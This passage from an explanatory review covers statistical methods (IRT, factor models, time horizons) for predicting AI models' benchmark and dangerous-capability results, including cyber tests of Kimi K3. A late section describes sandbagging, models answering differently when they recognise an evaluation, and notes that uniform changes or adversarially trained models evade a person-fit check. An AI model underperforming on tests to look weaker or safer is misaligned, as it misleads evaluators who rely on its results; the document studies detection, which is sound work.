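| IRT-based method from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Prediction with correction for observed errors | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression predicts a model's full score from its answers to the 50 questions, using the relationship between the two in the old models. It was one of the best methods for similar models and one of the worst for stronger ones, probably because it pulls estimates toward the old models' scores. The plain average doesn't use earlier models, so their lower scores can't bias it. The method in the last row uses earlier models' answers to predict a new model's answers to the remaining questions, then corrects for its errors on the 50 questions. Even for stronger models, it beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks,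 but the average gain was modest.

ATLAS held up better when Li and colleagues switched from testing it on a random sample of models to testing it on models released after those used to build it. On ARC, a science test, its average error in the reconstructed score rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. But later models aren't necessarily stronger, so this was probably a milder test than predicting the top 30% of models from the weaker half.

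Comparing a short test with an outside result is more informative than comparing it with the benchmark it was drawn from. Zhou and colleagues used their IRT model to select the 1,000 most informative questions from a set of 41,871, then compared the resulting ranking of AI models with a combined ranking from Chatbot Arena and a similar site, both based on people's votes. Among the stronger models, rank agreement with the human ranking was 0.90 for the selected questions and 0.24 for the full set. These values fit a comparison of seven models in which the selected questions put one of the 21 pairs in the wrong order and the full set put eight in the wrong order. With so few models, a handful of close pairs could account for the difference. The votes also reflect general preference, so they can't show whether scores for separate skills, such as arithmetic and chemistry, predict performance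 on work that needs those skills.

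## Predicting results on new tasks and whole benchmarks

A firm that wants a model to do its bookkeeping has no response matrix for its own ledgers, only the model's results on public tests, which may not closely resemble the job. Researchers imitate this situation by withholding whole tasks or benchmarks and predicting the results. The difficulty depends mainly on whether other models have already answered the withheld items and how closely those items resemble the rest.

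### A new model on tasks that other models have taken

Krumdick and colleagues built WILD, a dataset in which 65 models answered the same 109,564 items from 163 tasks and 27 benchmarks. They repeatedly split the models at random into 55 for training and 10 for testing, and split the tasks as well. In the main test, the data looked like this:

| | 16 calibration tasks | 112 withheld tasks |
|---|---|---|
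| 55 training models | All answers known | All answers known |
| 10 test models | A few answers known | To be predicted |

They fitted a multidimensional IRT model with a general ability $\theta_i^{G}$ that counts on every item:

$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\sigma\Big(a_j\big(\theta_i^{G}+\textstyle\sum_k K_{jk}\,\theta_{ik}-b_j\big)\Big)$$

Krumdick and colleagues use three abilities, including the general one, because parallel analysis found three components above chance. The first component explained almost 70% of the variance. The fitting procedure favours parameters that predict answers well from the general ability alone, which makes the estimates more stable when a new model has answered only a few items.

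For each test model, a program keeps the item parameters fixed and picks the next item whose answer should most reduce uncertainty in the predictions for the withheld tasks. If those tasks depended only on chemistry, the program would skip an arithmetic item that an ordinary adaptive test might choose because it reveals a lot about arithmetic skill.

After 16 answers, the predicted accuracies on the 112 withheld tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average, and after 128 answers by less than 6. Some of that error is unavoidable because Krumdick and colleagues measured each accuracy on 128 items. For a model with a true success rate of 50%, even a forecast of exactly 50% would differ from the measured accuracy by about 3.5 points on average. They made the program prefer items with short questions and answers, which cut the text needed to get the error below 7 points from 141,000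 tokens to 22,000.

This saves a lot of testing for anyone who has to evaluate many models. But the withheld tasks were new only to the ten test models. The other 55 had answered every item, and the program could not have made predictions without the difficulty, discrimination and loadings it estimated from their answers.

Many of the 112 tasks were also related to each other. Dozens are MMLU subjects, and the random split was by task, so a withheld MMLU subject nearly always had other MMLU subjects among the calibration tasks.

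With 16 answers, an IRT model with a single ability did about as well as one with three. The extra abilities became useful as answers accumulated, and with 128 answers the three-ability model had the lower error on every task. The extra abilities also helped predict the results of unusual AI models. The hardest to predict was a small version of Qwen2 specialized in mathematics, for which the three-ability model was much better even with 16 answers. A single ability is therefore enough for a rough forecast of most AI models, but separate abilities matter for specialized ones.

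WILD consists mostly of short tasks with clear right answers, and its main analysis leaves out models that reason at length before answering. A preliminary check with one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found no obvious loss of accuracy on 16 tasks.

### New questions in the same subject

*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) estimated models' abilities on one mathematics benchmark and used them to predict answers on another, without using other models' answers to the target items. The 41 models took the mathematics parts of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The skill map has 22 knowledge abilities, such as polynomials or graph theory, and 13 thinking abilities, such as diagnosing errors. A language model proposed the abilities and tagged the questions. Experts reviewed every ability and spot-checked a tenth of the tags.

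The statistical model is the same kind as SkillEval's. A new question has no answers from which to estimate its difficulty, so Zhang and colleagues gave every new question a difficulty of 0.5 on each ability and a discrimination of 1. If a question lists polynomials and graph theory, a model with levels of 0.8 and 0.4 on those abilities has inputs of 0.3 and −0.1. For a given model, two questions that list the same abilities therefore always get the same forecast, even if one is much harder.

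Even so, the results section reports AUCs, calculated separately for each model, of 0.77 to 0.81 across the six pairs of benchmarks. The abstract puts the top of the range at 0.86. Zhang and colleagues compare this with forecasts from a model's overall accuracy and from one-ability IRT, which both scored exactly 0.5. Both had to score 0.5 because, when all questions have the same difficulty, they give a model the same chance of success on every question, and tied predictions produce an AUC of 0.5.

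A more demanding comparison would give every model the same average profile. A model's estimated ability depends on how hard the questions are, so if calculus questions are hard for everyone, every model gets a low level in calculus. Suppose all models solve 80% of arithmetic questions and 30% of calculus questions, with equally many of each. A forecast that uses only these two rates, with no information about any particular model, has an AUC of 0.75. In SkillEval's tests on new models, the average profile ordered the questions almost as well as a profile based on thousands of the model's own answers, which suggests that this effect can be large.

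The result therefore shows that the relationship between ability labels and difficulty on one mathematics benchmark helps predict difficulty on another. This is useful to test designers, but it doesn't show whether the profiles capture differences between models.

Another of their checks does compare models, by estimating each ability separately on each benchmark and correlating the models' levels between benchmarks. Nineteen abilities had enough questions on all three benchmarks, and 14 of these had rank correlations above 0.5 for every pair of benchmarks. The median correlation across abilities and pairs was 0.66. This is reasonable agreement, but differences in general mathematical skill between models would produce it too. To rule that out, one would have to show that geometry levels on one benchmark correlate more strongly with geometry levels on another than with algebra levels. MMLU-Pro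 also took some of its questions from MMLU, so those two are not independent tests.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis in physics, chemistry and computer science and obtained AUCs between 0.77 and 0.79. Each subject had its own skill map, and the withheld questions came from the same benchmark, so the analysis carried nothing over from mathematics to physics.

### SkillEval without two of its benchmarks

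Arda and colleagues tried a harder test. They trained SkillEval on MATH, BBH and GPQA, then predicted answers to all 1,292 questions in MuSR, which sets puzzles in stories, and IFEval, which gives instructions about the form of the answer. The same 3,811 models appeared in training and testing, so only the questions were new.

The AUC on the two benchmarks together was 0.469, slightly worse than guessing. The forecasts must largely have failed to rank the questions and models within each benchmark. Misjudging which benchmark was easier would explain little of the low AUC, because randomly chosen models did about equally well on both.

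They also had SkillEval choose a model for each question, with these success rates:

| Method of choosing | MuSR | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| A random model for each question | 41.5% | 43.7% |
| The model with the best training accuracy, every time | 46.7% | 73.1% |
| SkillEval, without these benchmarks in training | 47.0% | 41.0% |
| SkillEval, with them in training | 54.4% | 82.0% |

The last row comes from a smaller set of withheld questions, so it is only roughly comparable. On MuSR, SkillEval solved about two more of the 756 questions than the single best model. On IFEval, it scored below random choice, though with 536 questions that difference could be due to chance. It also scored 32 points below the single best model there, a gap far too large to be chance, so a user would have done much better by ignoring the skill profiles and always using the generally strongest model.

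Missing skills are part of the explanation. With the two benchmarks withheld, 15 of the 100 skills had no training questions, and 14 of those occur in IFEval. But only 23% of IFEval's questions list any of these skills. Even if SkillEval's chosen models failed all of those questions, they would have solved only about 53% of the rest. The single best model must have solved at least 65% of the rest, even if it got all of the affected questions right. So SkillEval also chose badly on questions whose skills had all appeared in training.

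However, a skill can count as having appeared in training even if very few questions covered it. The skill named "Word Count Constraints" covers 418 questions, 414 of them mainly from IFEval. Removing IFEval leaves at most four questions to estimate each model's level on that skill. Counting only the skills with no training questions therefore understates how thin the training data had become.

The three training benchmarks may also barely test the ability to follow instructions. Arda and colleagues compared 81 base models with versions tuned to follow instructions. The tuned versions had clearly higher levels on IFEval's skills, while for most model families the levels on MATH and GPQA skills hardly changed or fell slightly. If so, a model's results in mathematics and science are little help in predicting whether it will keep to a word limit. Rearranging the skill labels would not add information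 that the training results lack. Arda and colleagues advise including benchmarks of the target kind in training.

### From weaker models to stronger ones

Sometimes the task is familiar but the model is better than any that has taken it. A developer may want to know how the next model will do before paying to train it. Early scaling laws predicted performance from size, data and computation, which developers often keep secret. In 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws, which start from benchmark scores instead. As Kearns describes the method, it first reduces the scores to a few principal components. An S-shaped curve then links the components to the score on another task:

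$$\text{score}_i=\sigma\Big(\beta_0+\textstyle\sum_k\beta_k\,t_{ik}\Big)$$

Here $t_{ik}$ is model $i$'s position on component $k$. The analyst fits the curve on weaker models and extends it to stronger ones. The components are a proxy for capability, so one curve can cover models from different developers even if nobody knows how they were trained.

Kearns suspected that principal components fit the quirks of particular tests too closely, because they have no separate term for what is specific to one test. To check, Kearns withheld each of the 19 BBH tasks in turn and estimated the capabilities of 4,395 models from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the relationship between these estimates and scores on the withheld task, using the lowest 80% of the scores, and tested the predictions on the top 20%. The table gives the average squared errors, on the transformed scale described earlier, for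 principal components, Kearns's factor model (which includes parameter count), and a curve based on parameter count alone.

| Capability estimate | Lower 80% of scores | Top 20% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns's factor model | 0.860 | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 0.907 | 1.473 |
| Parameter count alone | 1.699 | 3.561 |

All three did worse on the top scores, and size alone did much worse. A handful of benchmark results is a better basis for extrapolation than the number of parameters.

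The difference between the first two methods is less certain. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.637 for it, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size. That test treats the two sets of 19 errors as unrelated, although both methods predicted the same tasks. Pairing the errors by task makes the test more sensitive, but the published figures still give a p-value of about 0.18, which is not significant. One task, on working out when someone could have been somewhere, accounts for about 70% of the gap. Without it, the averages are 0.89 and 0.99. Across all 19 tasks, the factor model was better on 12 and worse on seven.

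The errors are also large enough to matter. On the median task, the factor model had a squared error of 0.53. If guessing plays no part, an error of that size means a model forecast to score 80% might actually score 89% or 66%.

The withheld task was also a familiar one, because thousands of weaker models had taken it and the strong models had taken 18 others from the same benchmark. Kearns chose the strong models by their scores on the withheld task, so the test covers scores above the range used for fitting, but not necessarily a new generation of models.

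### Rating what each task demands

If no model has attempted a task, its difficulty has to be estimated from the task's content. SkillEval's map records only whether a question needs a skill, so it may treat adding two small numbers the same as evaluating a hard sum. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* rates how much of each ability a question demands, from 0 (none) to 5 or more.

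Eleven of the 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is low for questions that probably appeared in models' training data, and volume, which is high for questions that combine many small steps. Each level has a written description and three example questions. A story that tests whether the reader notices someone's false belief may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate scale from 0 to 100 measures how hard it is to guess the answer.

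A language model applied these descriptions to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. To profile an AI model, one plots its success rate against the demand level on each scale and reads its ability from the curve. A profile of (1, 2, 4, 2) on four scales would suggest that the model will fail a task with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0), because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is 2.

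The ability levels do not depend on which other models took the test, unlike those from ordinary IRT. A new benchmark needs only ratings, and every question is rated on every scale, which avoids SkillEval's problem of columns with no training data. A new task may still make demands at levels that few training questions covered.

For predictions, the research team recommends training a program, called an assessor, rather than directly comparing the two profiles. The assessor takes a question's ratings and estimates the chance that a particular model will answer correctly. In tests with 15 language models, assessors predicted correctness better than programs trained on numerical summaries of the text or fine-tuned on the text itself, and their advantage was largest on new tasks and new benchmarks. Those are the right conditions to test, so the result is encouraging, but it covers only three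 families of models. An assessor could also beat other predictors on an unfamiliar benchmark and still not be accurate enough to rely on.

According to the same paper, atypicality, volume and guessability probably account for an important share of the accuracy. For example, if a model gets each of ten easy additions right 98% of the time, and the question counts as solved only when all ten are right, its success rate is 82%, although the demand for arithmetic is no higher than for one addition. Including volume as a separate factor improves the forecast and helps keep the effect of question length out of the arithmetic scale. But an assessor that succeeds mainly by counting steps and recognizing multiple-choice questions would be weak evidence for the 16 scales of ability and knowledge.

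*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) has since reused the ratings to train predictors that estimate risk from the prompt alone, before the model answers. These predictions could let a system decline a task or pass it to a person.

### Coding agents on a new benchmark

Agents that repair software take many steps, and a single run through a benchmark can cost hundreds of dollars. *Agent psychometrics* predicts their results by splitting an agent's ability into a part for the language model and a part for the scaffold:

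$$P(X_{msj}=1)=\sigma(\theta_m+\theta_s-b_j),\qquad \hat b_j=\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{f}_j+c$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the language model's parameter, $\theta_s$ is the scaffold's, and $b_j$ is the task's difficulty. For a new task, a linear formula estimates the difficulty from features $\mathbf{f}_j$. Some features are numerical summaries of the task's text, and others are a language model's ratings of, for example, how much specialist knowledge the task needs or how easy it is to check the solution.

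The split lets researchers combine leaderboards. Few complete agents appear on more than one, but many language models and scaffolds do.

The team used four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the harder and more varied SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and GSO, where an agent must make a program run nearly as fast as an expert's version. The table gives AUCs. The simple forecast uses only average success rates, and the ceiling comes from an IRT model fitted to all the answers, including the ones to be predicted.

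| What is new | Benchmark | Simple forecast | Best prediction | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing of model and scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Pairing of model and scaffold | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Some of the tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Some of the tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| The whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
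| The whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

Predictions for new pairings of agent components come close to the ceiling, because other agents have attempted every task and both components have results from other pairings. When the tasks are new, most of the gap to the ceiling remains.

On a wholly new benchmark, the task features closed a little over a third of the distance between the simple forecast and the ceiling, about the same share as when only some of the tasks were new. The simple forecast was less accurate, so an agent's record on other benchmarks was a poorer guide than its record on the same one. The two comparisons use somewhat different sets of agents, so the shares are not strictly comparable. The ratings by a language model also transferred better to a new benchmark than the numerical summaries of text did. Combining the two gave the best result on new tasks from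 either of these benchmarks, but the ratings alone did better on a wholly new benchmark.

These benchmarks are all about code, and SWE-bench Pro has nearly the same format as SWE-bench Verified. The method can't score a language model or scaffold that is missing from the training data, so it doesn't work for new releases until someone has tested them.

The features are also harder to rate for a new job than for a benchmark task, because they draw on the reference solution and the tests that decide whether a repair works. A manager who wants to delegate an unsolved problem usually has only its description. When the features were rated from the description alone, the AUC on new tasks fell from 0.845 to 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified and from 0.774 to 0.710 on GSO, where it was no better than the simple forecast. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it fell by only 0.01. How well a description alone predicts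 an agent's success therefore depends heavily on the kind of work.

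## Predicting dangerous capabilities

Researchers could check most of the forecasts described so far because the withheld tasks were harmless and someone had run them. Nobody can check in the same way whether a model would help a person make a biological weapon. A safety team has to reason from tests it can run to a task it can't, and this inference needs five premises:

1. The dangerous task needs certain skills, and the team knows which ones.
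2. Harmless tests measure those skills.
3. The team knows how the skills combine.
4. The task lies within the range that the tests covered.
5. The model's answers show what it can do.

### Which skills the task needs

For dangerous tasks, analysts have hardly any answers to check the skill map against. A skill missing from the map can mislead them even on a fractions test, where they have hundreds of pupils' answers.

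Even in software, which is an easier case, the skills needed are hard to identify. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a large collection of software tasks with known results. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used GPT-5.4 to grade these tasks on a range of factors, then checked which factors correlated with difficulty for AI. It concludes that simple, measurable properties of tasks poorly describe where current models are strong.

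A model also rarely has to do the whole task alone. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for comparing dangerous capabilities, defines such a capability as a model's ability to move an adversary forward along a path to misuse. An intruder who already knows how to move around a company's network may need a model only to write the code that breaks in. So a model's lack of a necessary skill is reassuring only if its user lacks that skill too.

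### Four skills at 90%

Suppose a task needs four skills, and a team is 90% sure that a model has each of them. If the four are independent, the chance that it has them all is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. But the doubts may be connected. If they all come down to one question, such as whether the model can stay on course during long work, it has either all four skills or none, and the chance is 0.9. If instead no more than one skill can be missing at a time, the four 10% risks add up to 40%, which leaves 0.6. Without further information, the team knows only that

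$$\max(0,\;4\times0.9-3)=0.6\;\le\;P(\text{all four})\;\le\;0.9$$

If a system has a 90% chance of having each of four skills, and the skills are independent, its chance of having all four is 0.66. The strong correlations between benchmarks suggest a higher value. The chance is about 0.79 if skill levels follow a bell curve, mastery means passing a threshold, and the four levels correlate at 0.73, the average for pairs of tests in Ilić and Gignac's data. Testing the skills one at a time can't determine the chance, because the same four results fit every value from 0.6 to 0.9. The range widens quickly with more skills. For ten skills at 90% each, independence gives 0.35, and the possible values run from 0 to 0.9.

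This calculation assumes that every skill is necessary. If a model can make up for missing knowledge by trial and error, its chance of success is higher.

Partial success on a real cyber test can also be a poor guide to whether a model can complete an attack. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test, ExploitBench, presents 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and records how far a model gets toward a working attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% but never reached the final milestone, which is running code of the attacker's choice. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

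On their other test, average progress made K3 look less dangerous than it was. That test simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, which sounds like half an attack, yet one of its ten attempts completed all 32 steps. An attacker can simply try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance, at least one of ten will succeed with a probability of 65%. (One success in ten is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and the simulated network had no active defenders.)

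### Forecasting cyber and biology results from ordinary tests

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the few explicit forecasts of a cyber score from general ability. The paper compares six forecasting methods, backtests them on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and uses one to forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents, including Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. That method uses a model's release date to predict its Elo rating (a measure of strength based on people's votes between answers), then uses the rating to predict its benchmark score. Because the backtest covered ordinary leaderboard scores, accuracy there is only weak evidence of accuracy on Cybench.

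Their forecasts also depended heavily on how much effort goes into bringing out a model's abilities. For the start of 2026, they predicted a success rate of 54% on SWE-bench Verified for general-purpose agents with little such effort, and 87% for the best agents. A quick safety test may resemble the low-effort case, while a determined attacker may get results closer to those of the best agents.

Kimi K3 provides a rough check of how well ordinary benchmark scores predict cyber scores. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that K3 came close to leading Western models, such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on popular benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench. A forecast that K3 would match that average would have been 44 points too high.

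The error for one model doesn't show how large such errors usually are, but the same article suggests a plausible reason why ordinary scores would predict dangerous skills for some models and not others. The reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The distilled model may match the stronger model on the kinds of tasks in those outputs and lag on everything else. Two models with the same ordinary scores could then differ greatly in dangerous skills, depending on how their developers trained them.

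UK AISI and CAISI estimate a latent ability from several cyber benchmarks, using a scale inspired by IRT. A 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of success to 91%. K3's position on the scale has an unusually wide margin of error because it is based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores cover more areas of cyber work.

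No one seems to have published a forecast of biology laboratory results from ordinary benchmarks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict performance in a wet lab, where people handle real materials. Scores on hazardous-knowledge questions can also be too high because similar questions were in the training data. The review cites one direct comparison, SPIKE-Bench, in which models' refusals poorly predicted the estimated functional risk of the protein sequences they generated.

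### General and specific skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

If dangerous skill came mainly from dangerous training material, a developer could remove the material and ordinary tests would then tell little about what remained. If it came mainly from general skill, ordinary tests would be more useful and removal would achieve less. Moonshot's next model provides a rare comparison. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these results on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

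| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without removing hacking material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, released version | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws had risen steadily as Moonshot scaled up post-training, the later stage that builds on a finished base model. Moonshot traced the rise to security content in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

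The removal eliminated 9.5 of the 57.2 points that separate the uncut version from K3. The other 47.7 points remained, so most of the improvement in hacking seems to have come with better general coding and agent skills. But this comparison may understate the contribution of specific material, because a filter can miss some of it and the base model may have learned about security earlier. In that case, general training would only have made the model better at using what it already knew.

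The test may also be very small. The four percentages in the table match 7, 19, 17 and 18 tasks solved out of 21. A larger test could produce the same percentages, but if there were only 21 tasks, the model solved just two fewer after the removal, which could easily be chance. The rise from 7 to 17 would be much less likely to be chance.

Even two direct tests of nearly the same dangerous skill can give very different results, as Moonshot's test and ExploitBench do for K3. In Moonshot's test, a model has to run code of its choice on the target. K3 did this in a third of the tasks, but never did it on ExploitBench. Moonshot gave models a hint, the source code and three attempts. Its targets included the Linux kernel, while all of ExploitBench's flaws are in one JavaScript engine.

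General benchmark scores would not have distinguished the hacking abilities of the two Kimi models well. In July, K3 scored near the leading models on popular benchmarks but solved a third of Moonshot's hacking tasks. In October, K3.1 Pro also scored near the leading models, with 65.7% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, but it solved four fifths of the hacking tasks. Forecasters using general scores would have overestimated K3's hacking ability, and if they had relied on K3's hacking results, they would have badly underestimated K3.1 Pro.

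### Tasks beyond the tested range

METR measures progress toward another capability that worries safety researchers, automating AI research itself. It puts tasks of many kinds on one scale by using the time they take people. The 50% time horizon, $h$, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out, the length of task at which a model succeeds with probability $p$ is

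$$t_p=h\left(\frac1p-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is an IRT curve with two changes. The logarithm of human time replaces the difficulty that IRT would estimate from AI answers, and the slope belongs to the AI model instead of the item. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if $\beta$ is 1, but only 45 minutes if $\beta$ is 0.5.

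The method assumes that the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI. *BRIDGE* (2026) supports this assumption. It fitted two-parameter IRT to results from several benchmarks and found that estimated difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a less regular relationship across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but the relationship was close to linear elsewhere. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

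Tasks of the same length can also differ widely in difficulty. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because they ignore this variation. A reply from METR's side, in the comments, disputes this because METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together. The reply compares three estimates of the 80% horizon for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5: the critic's 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty, the critic's 5 minutes for randomly chosen tasks, and METR's 42 minutes. Someone asking whether a model can reliably do a particular dangerous task would want to know which kind of estimate they had.

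The bigger problem comes when tests become too easy for the models. As this happened with its tasks, METR found its results more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026. By early March, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

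By June, testing could no longer set an upper limit on what the most capable models could do. METR (2026) tried to find a quick upper bound for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by testing it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but could not. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Without a measured upper bound, it inferred this partly from the trend among earlier models, partly from weaknesses it had seen, such as poor choices about which measures of success to pursue, and partly from information provided by Anthropic. That inference may well be the best available judgment.

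METR responded in its November 2026 update with more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

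These weaknesses involve different skills from those the old scale measures, so a model could handle longer and longer tasks with checkable answers and still choose research directions badly. Similarly, skill at mathematics was little help in predicting whether models would follow instructions. Progress on checkable tasks is therefore likely to make a model look closer to doing research unaided than it is. It may be a better guide to whether a model can do dangerous tasks whose results are easy to check, such as breaking into a computer.

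### Willingness and ability

The last premise is that a model's answers show what it can do, but many safety benchmarks measure propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when asked.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the study of 192 models mentioned earlier, shows how much of this testing concerns willingness. It first estimated a separate ability for each model on each of its eight benchmarks, and then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. Three factors explained 77% of the variance:

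| Factor | Main benchmarks | What the tests reward |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Refusing harmful requests; OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless ones |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Truthful answers; refusing harmful requests |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Refusing harmful requests; handling health questions safely |

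A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fit poorly, so one overall safety score would hide much of the variation between models. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models very similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlate at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, a stronger trade-off between refusal and over-refusal than Desai and colleagues found.

The factor names deserve some caution. Do-Not-Answer is a refusal test, but it belongs to the truthfulness factor. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which define the contextual harm factor, are also the only two of the eight tests scored by string matching, so that factor may partly reflect the scoring method. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two, and the paper reports that its data don't clearly favor either number.

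None of the three factors measures dangerous ability. A model that knows how to carry out an attack and always refuses gets a perfect score on a refusal test. A weak model that agrees to help and produces nonsense may get a low one. The first becomes dangerous if someone finds a way around its refusals, or downloads it and trains them away. For this reason, UK AISI and CAISI tested closed US models with their system-level safeguards switched off. (K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.)

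Ability and propensity also aren't correlated closely enough to infer one from the other. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' tendency toward unsafe actions in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and self-proliferation with their ratings from people's votes, and found only a weak correlation. *FUSE* used IRT to estimate models' hazardous knowledge, and separately measured how well they resisted repeated attempts to get harmful help. Over 41 months of releases, hazardous knowledge rose in every model family, but resistance improved in only some.

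*FUSE* also shows why a ranking isn't enough for safety decisions. Its automated judge ranked models in much the same order as three experts, but scored them 23.8 points higher on resistance and 18.4 points higher on harm, out of 100. *FUSE* therefore uses the judge only to rank models. A developer who has promised not to release a model above some level of danger needs to know how dangerous the model is, as well as how it ranks.

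Researchers can reduce the influence of refusals by asking questions that are harmless in themselves. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures dangerous capability with the multiple-choice questions of WMDP, which test only knowledge, and willingness with a separate set of harmful requests. It reports that models rarely refuse the WMDP questions, and it counts the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. This method works for open models, whose probabilities anyone can read. Written answers are less dependable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused two thirds of the WMDP questions in Desai and colleagues' tests.

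### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also recognize a test and answer differently because of it. Evaluators call this sandbagging when the aim is to look weaker or safer. IRT offers a way to look for such changes by checking how probable a model's pattern of right and wrong answers is. A model of middling ability should get most easy items right and most hard ones wrong. If it has a 90% chance of success on each of two easy items and a 10% chance on each of two hard ones, the probability that it gets both easy ones right and both hard ones wrong is 0.66. The probability of the reverse is 0.0001, although both patterns give a score of 50%.

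A person-fit statistic turns this into a check on a whole test:

$$l_z=\frac{\ell-E(\ell)}{\text{SD}(\ell)}$$

Here $\ell$ is the logarithm of the probability of the model's answers, given its estimated ability. The formula compares $\ell$ with the value expected for an ordinary test-taker of that ability, so a very negative result indicates an unusual pattern of answers.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested a check for changed behaviour on HarmBench by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The check was set so that it would also flag 10% of ordinary models. It flagged at least 90% of runs when behaviour changed on only some questions, but only 35% when it changed on every question, because a uniformly more cautious model looks like an ordinary model with a different level of caution. Comparing each model with its own earlier results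 caught 84% of the uniform cases. However, a newly trained model has no earlier results, and a model that has always underperformed has none that show its true ability.

The extra caution made these models refuse more, so they looked safer than they were, but none of them hid a dangerous skill. The same statistic could be applied to ability tests, though this experiment can't show how well it would work there. The models were also only following a prompt, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes that a model trained to vary its answers adversarially would probably be harder to catch.

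A model can be flagged without being deceptive, because a specialized model, or one that has seen some of the questions in training, can also miss easy items and solve hard ones. False alarms may even outnumber real cases. Suppose ten of 1,000 models underperform selectively, and the check flags 90% of them and 10% of the rest. It will flag nine underperforming models and 99 others, so only about one flag in 12 will be correct. That is acceptable only if flagged models are examined more closely before anyone alleges deception.

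### The costs of the two errors

A false alarm about a safe model costs money, takes time, and may delay a useful product. It can also keep the model from people who would use it well. Moonshot, for example, argues that open models help defenders find flaws in old software. False reassurance about a dangerous model may lead to an attack. This error is also hard to correct for open-weight models because, as Constantin points out, nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

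Let $p$ be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, $C_R$ the cost of false reassurance and $C_A$ the cost of a false alarm. Precautions have the lower expected cost when

$$p>\frac{C_A}{C_A+C_R}$$

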